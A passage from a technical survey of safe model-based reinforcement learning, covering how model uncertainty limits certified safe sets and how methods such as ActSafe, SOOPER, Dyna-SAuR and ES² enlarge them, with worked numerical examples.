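Gaussian processes require a lot of computation when there is a lot of data, so many methods use an ensemble of neural networks instead. The networks are trained on the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar states and to differ in states unlike any in the data, so large differences are a sign that the predictions may be unreliable.

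*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard terms "epistemic" for uncertainty from limited data or imperfect learning and "aleatoric" for uncertainty from randomness in the environment. Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, unlike any aleatoric uncertainty in the system.

Random variation and uncertainty about the average both shrink the certified set, but more data can reduce only the uncertainty. Suppose the strength of the cart's brakes varies by up to 0.5 m/s² from one stop to the next, and the designer is also unsure of the average by 1.3 m/s². The designer must allow for a total error of d = 1.8 m/s² and can certify 8.0 m/s at 10 m from the wall. Enough test stops would determine the average, leaving d = 0.5 m/s² and raising the limit to 9.5 m/s. More data would not raise it further, and excluding faster speeds is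 not conservative at that point, because the cart would hit the wall whenever its brakes were at their weakest.

A single bound can cover both kinds of uncertainty. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses such a bound for a simulated quadcopter in wind. Its Gaussian process accounts for limited data and for the wind's randomness, and the initial bound is three standard deviations wide on each side, or 99.7% confidence. The safety calculation needs the combined width, but the designer can't tell from that width alone how much more data would narrow it.

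### Other places where room is lost

Calculations with error bounds usually replace a complicated set with a simpler one that contains it. This keeps the guarantee valid but adds slack, which can come from several places:

- One Lipschitz constant often has to cover a whole region, like the steepest-slope bounds that Modares and colleagues improved on. If errors grow by a factor of 1.2 per step in one corner and don't grow elsewhere, the ten-step margin is 0.26 everywhere, although 0.1 would be enough for paths that avoid the corner.
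- If the points of a grid are 0.5 m apart and the safety value can change by at most 1 per metre, a state halfway between two points may be 0.25 less safe than either, so a strict method subtracts 0.25 from both.
- Fisac and colleagues bound each component of the error separately, which puts a box around what would more naturally be an ellipsoid. With three equally uncertain components, the corners of the box are 1.7 times as far from the centre as its faces. To keep 95% confidence for all three together, z also has to rise from 1.96 to 2.39.
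- *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) encloses the possible states after each step in an ellipsoid. The next step adds new uncertainty, and the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so the method encloses it in a larger one. Gronauer and colleagues do the same. If one ellipse reaches 1 sideways and 0.1 upwards, and another reaches 0.1 sideways and 1 upwards, their true sum reaches 1.1 in both directions. The ellipse from Gronauer and colleagues' formula reaches 1.42, and the slack carries over into every later step.

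### Making five models agree

Gronauer and colleagues' safety filter, ensemble model predictive safety certification, trains five small neural networks to predict the next state and its spread. When the agent proposes an action, the filter looks for the closest action that begins a safe plan. Each network predicts its own tube around the plan, and every tube must satisfy the constraints and end in a terminal set that the method treats as safe. A single network that deviates from the others can therefore rule out a harmless action.

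When the filter finds no plan that satisfies all five networks, it continues with its last valid plan. Such failures usually occurred in 0–2% of time steps, depending on the settings, but reached about 39% in the worst case on a simulated robot arm. If they continue for as many steps as the plan is long, the filter turns the constraints into penalties. The terminal set, which is the convex hull of states from which the filter found a plan during earlier training, isn't certified either. The guarantee thus depends on assumptions that may fail, and the agents did break constraints in some tasks.

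The team tested the method in simulation on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a two-jointed arm and a drone. A simple safe controller first collected 8,000 samples per task, which would take less than three minutes on a machine that acts 50 times a second. The networks then learned either the dynamics from scratch or a correction to a physical model whose parameters were 20% off.

Adding this rough physical model cut constraint violations about tenfold, with none on the pendulum task and almost none on the drone task. The reward also rose, substantially for the pendulum and slightly for the drone and the arm. An inaccurate model can thus improve both safety and performance if the networks only have to learn its errors. Gronauer and colleagues attribute the gain in reward to more accurate planned paths. They compared violations and rewards but not the sizes of the certified sets, so it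 is unclear whether a larger safe set also contributed.

They also tested 54 combinations of settings on the pendulum, running each five times. Larger ensembles led to fewer violations, although the team warns that each extra network also makes the filter more conservative. Letting the terminal set grow more slowly also reduced violations but lowered the reward. This is evidence that a smaller set reduces performance, but it is only indirect because slower growth also changes which data the agent collects.

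### Filters that learn from images

A robot that works from camera images often has no equations for what it sees. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced latent safety filters for such tasks, such as keeping a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. A neural network called a world model, trained on recorded images and actions, compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state. The filter then learns a safety value from these predictions, much as other methods learn one from a simulator. *AnySafe* (2025) extends this approach by letting the operator change the constraint at run time with an image of what to avoid.

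Nobody knows in advance how wrong such a model may be. In a simulated example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the training images never showed a car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the real car drive into the forbidden region.

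Their filter, UNISafe, counts a prediction as a failure if the model is too ignorant to make it reliably. It measures ignorance with an ensemble:

ignorance = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the two terms cancel, so randomness alone doesn't count as ignorance. The team sets the threshold with held-out data, so that most familiar situations fall below it.

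In one test, the car had only three state variables, so Seo and colleagues could calculate the true safe set and compare it with the set each filter had learned. The training data contained no failures.

| What the filter treats as a failure | Safe states it accepts | Unsafe states it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance above the calibrated threshold | 93% | 95% |
| Ignorance above a stricter threshold | 85% | 96% |
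| Ignorance above a looser threshold | 98% | 43% |
| Ignorance and randomness mixed together | 88% | 97% |

The stricter threshold excluded 1% more of the unsafe states, but also another 8% of the safe ones. Combining aleatoric uncertainty (randomness) with epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) also made the accepted set smaller.

The effect was larger when a simulated arm had to pull a block from a stack without toppling the top one. UNISafe succeeded in 72% of attempts, failed in 20% and ran out of time in 8%. The version that mixed the two kinds of uncertainty failed slightly less often, in 18%, but ran out of time in 28% and succeeded in only 54%. A latent filter that ignored uncertainty succeeded in 68% and failed in 30%.

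Ensemble disagreement is a less reliable warning over long predictions. Berger and colleagues studied a common type of image-based world model on four simulated control tasks. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, later predicted states tended to drift back towards familiar ones. Disagreement then fell, even though the predictions had become less accurate. In models that work directly with positions and speeds, error and disagreement typically grow together. In an image-based filter, this drift could hide errors that should have shrunk the safe set.

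In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) therefore measure the error directly. After each new image, their filter compares the latent state it had predicted with the one it infers from the image. It then draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius that depends on recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value in that ball. The radius starts at a preset maximum and then follows a percentile of the recorded errors, beginning with the 80th. The percentile rises by 4 points whenever an error exceeds the radius and falls by 1 point otherwise, so in the long run about one error in five exceeds the radius.

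In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed, and the earlier filters let the car collide. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the jump in prediction error and steered away in time. On a simulated robot arm with mismatched timing or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, but some of its runs also went unfinished, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention, which a larger safe set would not fix.

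The method has no formal safety guarantee. It limits how often the error exceeds the radius, and only if new runs resemble the calibration data. It also reacts only after the model has been wrong, which may be too late if the first large error comes at the edge of the safe set.

### How much return model error costs

The quantitative evidence is thin. None of these experiments varies the model's error in steps and measures both the size of the safe set and the return. Gronauer and colleagues tested a physical model with only one level of error. Seo and colleagues measured the accuracy of the safe set on the car task but the success rate on the block task, so their figures don't link safe-set accuracy to success rate.

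*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) comes closest, with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target past a window-shaped obstacle. The team held the model's error at 10% and varied the safety margins around the obstacles and joint limits. Most planners with a safety condition failed less often than a naive one, but an over-conservative planner did not. The team had to choose the margins by hand because none of the planners accounts for model error directly.

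## Enlarging the safe set by learning a better model

When model error keeps the safe set small, the agent can enlarge the set by collecting data. Most methods for doing this repeat four steps:

1. The agent acts inside the current safe set and records each state, action and next state.
2. The method refits the model and tightens the error bound wherever the data allow it.
3. It recomputes the safe set under the tighter bound.
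4. The agent continues in the new set, where it may reach states it could not test before.

In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai use this loop for robots whose equations are known except for a few parameters, such as the mass of a link. They first train a backup policy in simulation that takes the state and these parameters as input. On the robot, a filter simulates the backup policy from the current state, using several parameter values that still fit the data, and switches to that policy if the predicted safety margin is too small. Each new transition updates the range of plausible values. In simulations of a quadrotor with eight state variables and an arm with three joints, this method avoided obstacles more reliably than a fixed safe set computed for the expected parameter values.

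### How one test certifies the next

The loop is harder to run when the unknown part of the model is a whole function. Suppose the strength of the cart's brakes may vary with speed, by at most 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s. The cart starts every test stop 10 m from the wall. Each measurement gives 5 m/s², with an error of up to 0.2 m/s², so braking of at least 4.8 m/s² is guaranteed at any tested speed. Above the highest tested speed, the guaranteed braking falls by 0.5 m/s² for each extra 1 m/s. A hard stop also tests all the lower speeds, because the cart passes through them as it slows.

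| Highest speed tested | Guaranteed braking at 9 m/s | Certified speed 10 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m/s | 2.3 m/s² | 8.5 m/s |
| 8.5 m/s | 4.55 m/s² | 9.7 m/s |
| 9.7 m/s | 4.8 m/s² | 9.8 m/s |

Each test takes place at a speed that the previous test certified. The certified speed levels off at 9.8 m/s, just below the true limit of 10 m/s, because of measurement error. If braking deceleration could vary by 2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, the first test would certify only 6.3 m/s. If it could vary without limit, the cart could never safely go faster than 4 m/s.

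In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove this last point in general. Once a safe set is the largest its model allows, it can grow only if data from inside the set improve the model outside it, which requires some assumption of continuity. The loop therefore ends when the set is the largest the model allows and the model is as precise as data from the set can make it, which they call an equilibrium.

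The algorithm alternates between computing the largest safe set and refining the model. In theory, the set only grows and the model's uncertainty only shrinks until the two reach equilibrium. But finding the most precise model is NP-hard, so an exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. The practical version uses a simpler test to rule out possible transitions, which may leave some uncertainty that the data could have removed. On classic control tasks, this version expanded the safe sets without violating any constraints and converged within a few rounds.

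### What makes the growth provable

With noisy data, the proofs need an error bound that is calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μ_n(s, a)| ≤ β_n σ_n(s, a)

for every state s, action a and round n at once. Here f is the true dynamics, μ_n the model's prediction, σ_n its standard deviation and β_n a multiplier. An interval that holds 95% of the time in one state will probably fail somewhere among thousands of states, so β_n has to be larger than the usual 1.96.

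For Gaussian processes, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use

β_n = B + √(2(γ_n + 1 + ln(d/δ))),

where B limits how irregular the model's error can be, γ_n is the most information the data so far could give about it, and d is the number of state variables. With B = 2, γ_n = 10, d = 4 and δ = 0.05, β_n is about 7.5. A strict guarantee can thus require an error range almost four times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

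As with the robot that measured hazards, the dynamics or the constraint must also be smooth. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a short proof for a quantity g that must stay at or above a limit h and can change by at most L per unit of distance. The method certifies a new state s if some certified state s′ satisfies

l(s′) − L·|s − s′| ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lower bound on g(s′). The true g(s′) is at least l(s′), and g can fall by at most L·|s − s′| on the way to s, so g(s) is at least h. If all the earlier states are safe, the new ones are too, and by induction the set never includes an unsafe state. The proof also keeps only the overlap of all the bounds so far, which means that a later, wider estimate cannot undo an earlier certificate.

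Finally, the proofs assume that γ_n grows slowly, so that the agent eventually runs out of things to learn. Vignola and colleagues, for example, require γ_n³ to grow more slowly than the number of measurements, which holds for several common types of Gaussian process.

### Growth inside a Lyapunov function's level sets

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combines these ingredients in a method that many later methods build on. It defines safety as the ability to return to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. The engineer supplies a rough model of the dynamics, a policy that is safe close to the goal, and a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, v might be its energy.

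A level set contains all states where v is at most some number c. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state in the set except the goal, the system never leaves the set and eventually reaches the goal. The set is then control-invariant.

The model is uncertain, so the method uses an upper bound on the next value of v:

u_n(s, a) = v(μ_n(s, a)) + L_v β_n σ_n(s, a),

where L_v limits how fast v can change. It checks the states on a grid and requires

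u_n(s, π(s)) < v(s) − Kτ.

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the grid. The constant K = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v combines the limits on how fast v, the dynamics and the policy can change. Subtracting Kτ accounts for the states between grid points.

Suppose a system has one state variable, with v(s) = |s| and Kτ = 0.05. At s = 2, the model predicts a next state of 1.2 ± 0.4. The next value of v is at most 1.6, below the required 1.95, so this state passes. At s = 4, the prediction is 2.4 ± 1.6. The next value of v could be as high as 4.0, above the required 3.95, so this state fails and the level set cannot include it. If new data narrow the range at s = 4 to ± 0.8, the upper bound falls to 3.2 and the state passes.

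In each round, the method looks for the policy that allows the largest level set. The agent then explores from within that set. An exploratory action does not have to lower v, as long as the next state is sure to remain in the level set, because the current policy can take over from there. For example, if the level set reaches c = 3, the agent may try an action at s = 2 that leads to 2.5 ± 0.3. Among all such pairs of state and action, the agent measures the one with the widest range of possible next values of v.

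### What the expansion theorem guarantees

Berkenkamp and colleagues compare their method with an ideal learner that starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of v to within ε everywhere inside its current set. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified level set is safe for the real system and no measurement takes the system out of the true safe region. With the same probability, the method certifies at least as many pairs of state and action as the ideal learner after n* measurements, where n* is the smallest number that satisfies

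n* / (β² γ) ≥ C q (N + 1) / (L_v² ε²).

Here β and γ are the values after n* measurements, q is the number of state variables, C depends on the noise, and N is the number of pairs on the grid that an ideal learner could certify.

N makes the guarantee impractical for large systems, because this grid covers actions as well as states. With 100 points per variable, a quadrotor with ten state variables and four controls has 10²⁸ state-action pairs. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary. They also note that the check need not run in real time, because the agent can keep using an earlier certified policy until the check finishes.

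The certified set is always a level set of v, so more data cannot remove the loss caused by its fixed shape. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach any state in the set that it wants to measure. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the method requires manually resetting the system at every time step.

### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it back up once it leaned too far. The initial model assumed too low a mass and ignored friction, so the policy designed from it pushed too gently and was safe only in a small region. The agent improved a neural network policy and then computed the largest safe level set for it, instead of searching directly for the policy with the largest set. The theorem's guarantee of expansion therefore doesn't apply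 to this version. They also fixed β_n at 2, which gives high confidence in each state separately but not in all of them together.

After 50 measurements, the safe set had grown considerably and the new policy brought the pendulum upright much more effectively. The pendulum never fell. The experiment can't show how much the larger set contributed to the improvement in performance, because the better model would have helped the policy even inside the original set, and the team did not train a policy with the new model and the old set for comparison.

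Later planning methods avoid a grid over the whole state space. The method of Prajapat and colleagues, for instance, needs only a small known safe set where each plan can end. An engineer can build this set by sampling models that fit the data and finding one Lyapunov function that works for all of them. The set can be enlarged as new data rule out models. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with an approximation that needs less computation. Its planner picks the path with the largest sum of model standard deviations among the paths that satisfy all the safety constraints.

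### Certifying whole policies

ActSafe (As et al.) certifies policies rather than states. Its safe set contains the policies whose expected total cost per episode stays within a budget d under every plausible model. This limits only the average cost and does not guarantee safety at every step.

The method can add a new policy to the safe set if it is similar enough to one already there. It takes the known policy's worst-case cost, adds an allowance for how differently the two policies act, and checks that the total does not exceed the budget d. If d is 10 and the known policy's worst-case cost is 7, the method can add a policy with an allowance of 2 immediately. It can add one with an allowance of 4 only after better data lower the known policy's worst-case cost to 6.

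ActSafe begins with an expansion phase that ignores the reward, because reward alone may not lead the agent to informative data. In each episode of this phase, it runs the safe policy whose path has the highest total model uncertainty. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing the reward within the enlarged safe set.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget. They also prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best one the method could certify after H rounds of expansion if it knew the dynamics precisely enough. The proofs assume smooth dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise, a calibrated model and at least one policy known to be safe. The bound on the number of episodes is loose, since one term grows with the sixth power of the episode's length. The version of the method in the theorem is hard to implement, so the practical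 version uses an ensemble of models and checks the constraint against the worst prediction it can find.

ActSafe, using Gaussian processes, explored a pendulum and a pole on a cart for ten episodes, then used the learned model to plan a swing-up. It broke no safety constraints during learning. A version that ignored model uncertainty when checking safety did break them, but reached a higher reward. This is evidence that a cautious error bound lowers the reward, although that version had also learned from states that ActSafe was not allowed to visit.

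### Expansion from camera images

As and colleagues then tested ActSafe on Safety Gym navigation tasks, where a simulated robot saw only camera images. For the first 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, the robot collected data without any safety requirement, because a newly initialized network cannot predict danger. After that, ActSafe broke the constraints much less than the other methods. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method that broke the constraints much more.

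In three further tasks, the robot received a reward only when it succeeded. ActSafe broke the constraint only once and clearly outperformed an agent that pursued the reward from the start. On a similar swing-up task, an agent that added a bonus for uncertainty to its reward also learned a useful policy, while agents that acted at random or pursued only the reward did worse than ActSafe.

These results show that seeking out uncertain states helps, but they don't necessarily show that it helps by enlarging the safe set. Even without safety constraints, an agent that pursues a rare reward may never find it. As and colleagues measured rewards and costs, but not how many policies the method could certify before and after expansion.

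### A cautious policy to fall back on

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, uses reward throughout training. It starts with a prior policy that is safe but may perform poorly. An engineer might train this policy in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent may take the action; otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

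The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty λσ_n to the predicted cost of each step, where σ_n is the model's uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. If the estimate for the next action is 7, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. If later data reduce the estimate to 5, the total is 9 and the agent can take the same action. SOOPER only checks this total against the budget, so it never has to compute a safe set explicitly. The set of policies that pass the check grows as the model improves.

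The agent learns its task policy inside the model. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the return that the prior policy would collect from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior policy when it can do better safely. Its reward also includes a bonus of

(γ^t λ_explore + √(γ^t) λ_expand) σ_n

at each step t. The first part encourages the agent to look for reward and the second to enlarge the set. The second fades more slowly. With γ = 0.99, it still has 37% of its weight after 200 steps, compared with 13% for the first.

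Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode stays within the expected-cost budget with high probability. They also bound the regret over N episodes, measured as lost return, by a term that grows as √N times a power of the information gain. ActSafe's performance guarantee applies only to the final policy and allows poor performance during learning.

The proof strongly restricts the prior policy, whose expected cost from every state must be no higher than the best policy's. It also needs a very large λ. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, β = 7.5, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1, the formula gives a λ of about 22,000 if the model's prior variance is also at most 1. A standard deviation of just 0.001 at one step would then add 22 to the predicted cost. With a budget of 10, the prior policy would choose almost every action. A practical system would need a much smaller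 penalty, which the theorem would not cover.

### A race car that learned on the track

The team tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five, and on each task it performed at least about as well as any other method that stayed within the budget. It also worked with camera images and with a prior policy trained on two million recorded transitions.

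The most realistic test used a remote-controlled race car, which chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simple physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the prior policy. Some of this gain may have come from finding better policies that the first model already permitted, because the main experiments did not measure how the set of permitted policies grew.

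Vignola and colleagues argue that ActSafe and SOOPER are often too conservative and that the uncertainty bonuses are hard to tune. Their method randomly samples several plausible models and requires the policy to stay within the budget in each one. The policy maximizes reward, but if the resulting path would provide too little information, a constraint forces it to collect more.

The guarantee requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the true dynamics. The sufficient number is

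M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))),

where φ grows as the required accuracy becomes stricter. With B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, one state variable needs 59 samples and four need about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, in simulation and on a real robot, but with fewer samples the formal guarantee no longer applies.

### Better predictions inside a fixed set

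A better model can give the agent more freedom even if the designer never changes the formula for the safe set. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use a barrier function h with a fixed ellipse as its safe set. Their filter requires

h(next state) ≥ 0.3 h(present state) + S,

where S is a high percentile of the recent prediction errors. Under this rule, the system can hold a constant value of h only if h is at least S/0.7. With S = 0.05, it has to stay where h is at least 0.071. If a better model reduces S to 0.01, it can stay where h is 0.014, much closer to the edge.

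The team ran 100 simulations of a pole on a cart and 100 of a quadrotor, all with inaccurate initial models. With the error term S, the system stayed in the ellipse throughout training in 100% of cart runs and 98% of quadrotor runs. Without S, the figures were 19% and 0%. These results support allowing for model error, but the team did not measure how much closer to the edge the system could go as the model improved. The formal target allows a 2% chance of violating the barrier condition at each step. If violations were independent, only about 13% of 100-step runs would have none, so the simulated runs were much safer than the guarantee alone would imply.

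### Training a filter to avoid uncertain states

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that learns the filter itself. It trains an ensemble of seven neural networks to predict the next state and measures the uncertainty that comes from limited data. A state-action pair counts as certain if this uncertainty is at most a threshold λ₁, which the method sets from the training data.

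The method then trains a filter inside the model to avoid both failures and uncertain pairs. The filter earns 1 for every step that is safe and certain. When it leaves that region, it receives −1/(1 − γ) and the simulated run ends. If this happens after T steps, its return is

(1 − 2γ^T) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the return is −100 if the system leaves the region immediately, about 0 if it stays for 69 steps, and 100 if it never leaves. The filter therefore learns to keep the system in the region for as long as possible.

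For each state, the filter excludes part of the range of actions. If the action is a single force between −1 and 1, the filter outputs a number u. The sign of u determines which end of the range is excluded, and its size determines how much. For example, u = 0.25 excludes the lowest quarter of the range and allows forces from −0.5 to 1. A penalty on the size of u discourages the filter from excluding more than necessary.

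Once the filter is ready, the agent uses it while training a task policy on the model and on 40,000 steps in the real environment. The new data enlarge the certain region, and the method then retrains the model, the filter and the policy from scratch. Eisele and colleagues give no formal safety guarantee, and the filter's safety depends on the model's accuracy in the certain region.

For the first five models from one run on CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top, the prediction error was below 0.01 at every tested point in the certain region. The region where the model was accurate was considerably larger than the certain region, so the threshold excluded many states that the model could already predict well.

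### CartPole and Walker

In the CartPole task, the cart had to reach a goal 4.1 units from the centre of the track without dropping the pole or passing the end of the track at 4.8. In the Walker task, a two-legged simulated robot with 17 state variables had to walk without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. The team compared the method with three others: PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes expected violations; DH-RL, which learns a filter by direct trial and error; and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based method without safety measures. Each method was run ten times per task.

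Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any of them on both tasks, and it had at most one per run on CartPole. Its return was the highest of the three safe methods on CartPole and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna had a higher return than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

These counts leave out the initial data, which the team collected without safety constraints. CartPole needed 30,000 steps of it and Walker needed 4 million. On a machine that acts 50 times a second, collecting that data would take 10 minutes for CartPole and 22 hours for Walker. Eisele and colleagues note that recorded data from any other controller could be used instead, but few real machines will have such varied data before they have a safe controller.

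The CartPole experiment gives better evidence of a link between expansion and return than the others do. The goal lay far outside the initial certain region, so an agent that stayed in that region could not have reached it. As the region grew, the return gradually rose. The team retrained each policy from scratch, so the later policies did not benefit from earlier policy training. However, the team mapped the certain region, not the smaller set of states from which the filter could keep the system inside it.

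They also trained filters without the penalty for excluding actions. On CartPole, such a filter still prevented failures well, but the agent's return was lower. This suggests that unnecessary restrictions reduced the return, although the test changed which actions the filter allowed and did not measure the size of the safe set.

On Walker, the region where the model is certain grew less and the return stopped improving. Dyna-SAuR does not reward the agent for visiting uncertain states, so this region grows only where the agent goes while pursuing the task and doing some random exploration. Eisele and colleagues suggest adding a deliberate search for informative data, as ActSafe and SOOPER already do.

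## How far the safe set needs to grow

An agent that searches for informative data needs to know when to stop, because certifying a state takes measurements and the agent may never need that state. The parcel robot, for example, has to certify its doorway but not every corner of the second room. Early methods expanded the safe set as far as they could before they turned to the reward. Later methods stop when further expansion can't improve the policy by much, or expand the set only where a promising policy would go.

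### Expanding in every direction

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) describes the rule that SafeOpt and its early successors followed to expand the safe set. The agent moves on a grid and knows where each move leads, but it has only upper and lower bounds on each cell's safety margin. A certified cell is an expander if a reading there might certify at least one new cell. The agent travels to the expander with the widest range between its bounds, takes a reading and updates the safe set. It repeats this until the range at every expander is narrower than a tolerance ε.

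They prove that the expansion finishes within t* steps, where t* is the smallest t that satisfies

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C·N·D / ε².

As before, β_t sets the width of the error ranges and γ_t is the most information the readings could give. N is the number of cells the agent could ever certify, and D is the number of steps between the two cells furthest apart. On a map of 40 by 30 cells without hazards, N is 1,200 and D is 68, so their product is about 82,000. Halving the cell width roughly quadruples N and doubles D, which raises the bound at least eightfold even though the terrain is the same.

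Some of this growth comes from the proof method. Prajapat and colleagues work in a continuous space, and their bound on the number of readings doesn't depend on grid spacing. Their robot can also take its next reading at any certified point that is still uncertain enough, so it doesn't have to cross the whole map to reach the most uncertain one. But the number of readings still grows with how much there is to learn about the whole region, including parts the task doesn't require.

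### Stopping when nothing outside could be better

Wachi and Sui's early-stopping rule, ES², tests whether expanding the safe set could still increase the agent's reward. It sets up an imaginary problem in which the agent may enter any cell that might be safe. Certified cells give the lowest reward consistent with the data, and all other cells give the highest. If the best policy for this problem never leaves the certified set, the agent stops expanding it.

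Suppose a certified cell gives a reward of at least 6 per step, and an uncertified cell might give 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the certified cell is worth at least 60. If the other cell is three steps away and the agent earns nothing on the way, going there is worth up to about 66, so the agent keeps expanding the safe set. If the cell is ten steps away, going there is worth at most about 31, so the agent has no reason to find out whether it is safe.

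A variant called P-ES² also uses the probability that each uncertified cell is safe. It stops sooner but doesn't guarantee near-optimal reward. Wachi and Sui tested both rules on a simulated rover, using elevation data from Mars and a randomly generated reward. Slopes steeper than 25° were unsafe. In the table, 1 is the reward of an agent that knew the safe cells and rewards in advance.

| Method | Reward |
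|---|---|
| SafeMDP, which only expands the set | 0.34 |
| Full expansion, then reward | 0.49 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an older method that pursues reward | 0.59 |
| ES² | 0.78 |
| P-ES² | 0.81 |

None of the methods led to an unsafe action. The rewards cover the whole run, including the time each rover spent expanding its safe set, so early stopping helps mostly by saving time and would matter less on a longer mission. In theory, full expansion also ends with a near-optimal policy.

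ES² has its own weakness, which is that once it stops expanding the certified set, it confines the agent to the cells that the imaginary problem's best policy moves to. Suppose the reward is known to be between 4 and 5 in certified cell A and between 1 and 10 in certified cell B, where it is actually 9. A has the better lower bound, so the agent stays there and never learns B's true reward. The near-optimality theorem for ES² therefore seems to need accurate reward estimates inside the certified set before the expansion stops. Letting the agent choose among all certified cells would solve the problem in this example.

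### Certifying only what the goal requires

An agent can also take fewer measurements by choosing where to expand the safe set. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) do this in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. Their agent doesn't know where its actions lead, and their outcomes are partly random. It knows the rewards, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. It also has a measure of how similar an action in one state is to an action in another. In their example, a tightrope walker learns about a high rope by practising on one close to the ground, because a step has the same effect on both.

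Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), repeats three steps:

1. It computes the best policy under the most favourable dynamics that fit the data, and lists every action this policy would take on the way to the goal.
2. If all of these actions are certified, the agent follows the policy.
3. Otherwise, ASE picks out the listed actions that are available in certified states but are not yet certified themselves. The agent then practises similar actions that it already knows to be safe, until the data show whether it could return after taking the new ones.

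New data can change the optimistic policy, so the agent drops a direction when it no longer looks promising.

To certify an action, the agent has to identify every state the action could lead to. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every possible outcome has at least some known minimum probability. If the minimum is 0.1, the chance of missing a given outcome in 100 tries is at most 0.003%. They also assume that the agent can always find similar enough actions to try inside its certified set.

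The tests of ASE used a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous cells and a simple platform game, where a bad jump could make a fall unavoidable some time before it happened. ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps before converging than the other safe methods, including a version of ASE that expanded the safe set in all directions. None of the safe methods reached a dangerous state, while R-Max, a standard exploration method without safety measures, reached an average of 5,016 dangerous states on the grid and 542 in the game.

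Because the two versions of ASE certify actions in the same way, this is fairly clean evidence that directed expansion saves effort, though it comes from two small worlds with five trials in each. Roderick and colleagues say that their theoretical bound on the number of suboptimal steps, which grows with the total number of states and actions, does not capture the gain from guiding the exploration.

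### A stopping test on a small grid

Prajapat and colleagues distinguish two aims for a robot that knows its own dynamics but not where the hazards are. It can learn as much as it safely can, or explore only as far as it must to minimize a known loss, such as the distance to a target.

For the narrower aim, the pessimistic and optimistic sets provide a stopping test. The pessimistic goal is the certified state with the lowest loss, and the optimistic goal is the state with the lowest loss among those that might be safe. With high probability, the loss of the best truly safe state lies between the losses of these two goals. If the pessimistic goal is as good as the optimistic one, further exploration can't improve it.

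In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid with three rows and four columns towards a target in the top right corner. The loss is the number of moves to the target, so it is 3, 2, 1 and 0 along the top row and rises by 1 with each row down. At first, the robot has certified only the leftmost cells of the top and middle rows as safe.

| Latest reading | Lowest certified loss | Lowest loss that might be safe | Undecided cells |
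|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Top row, first cell | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Top row, second cell | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Top row, third cell | 1 | 1 | 7 |

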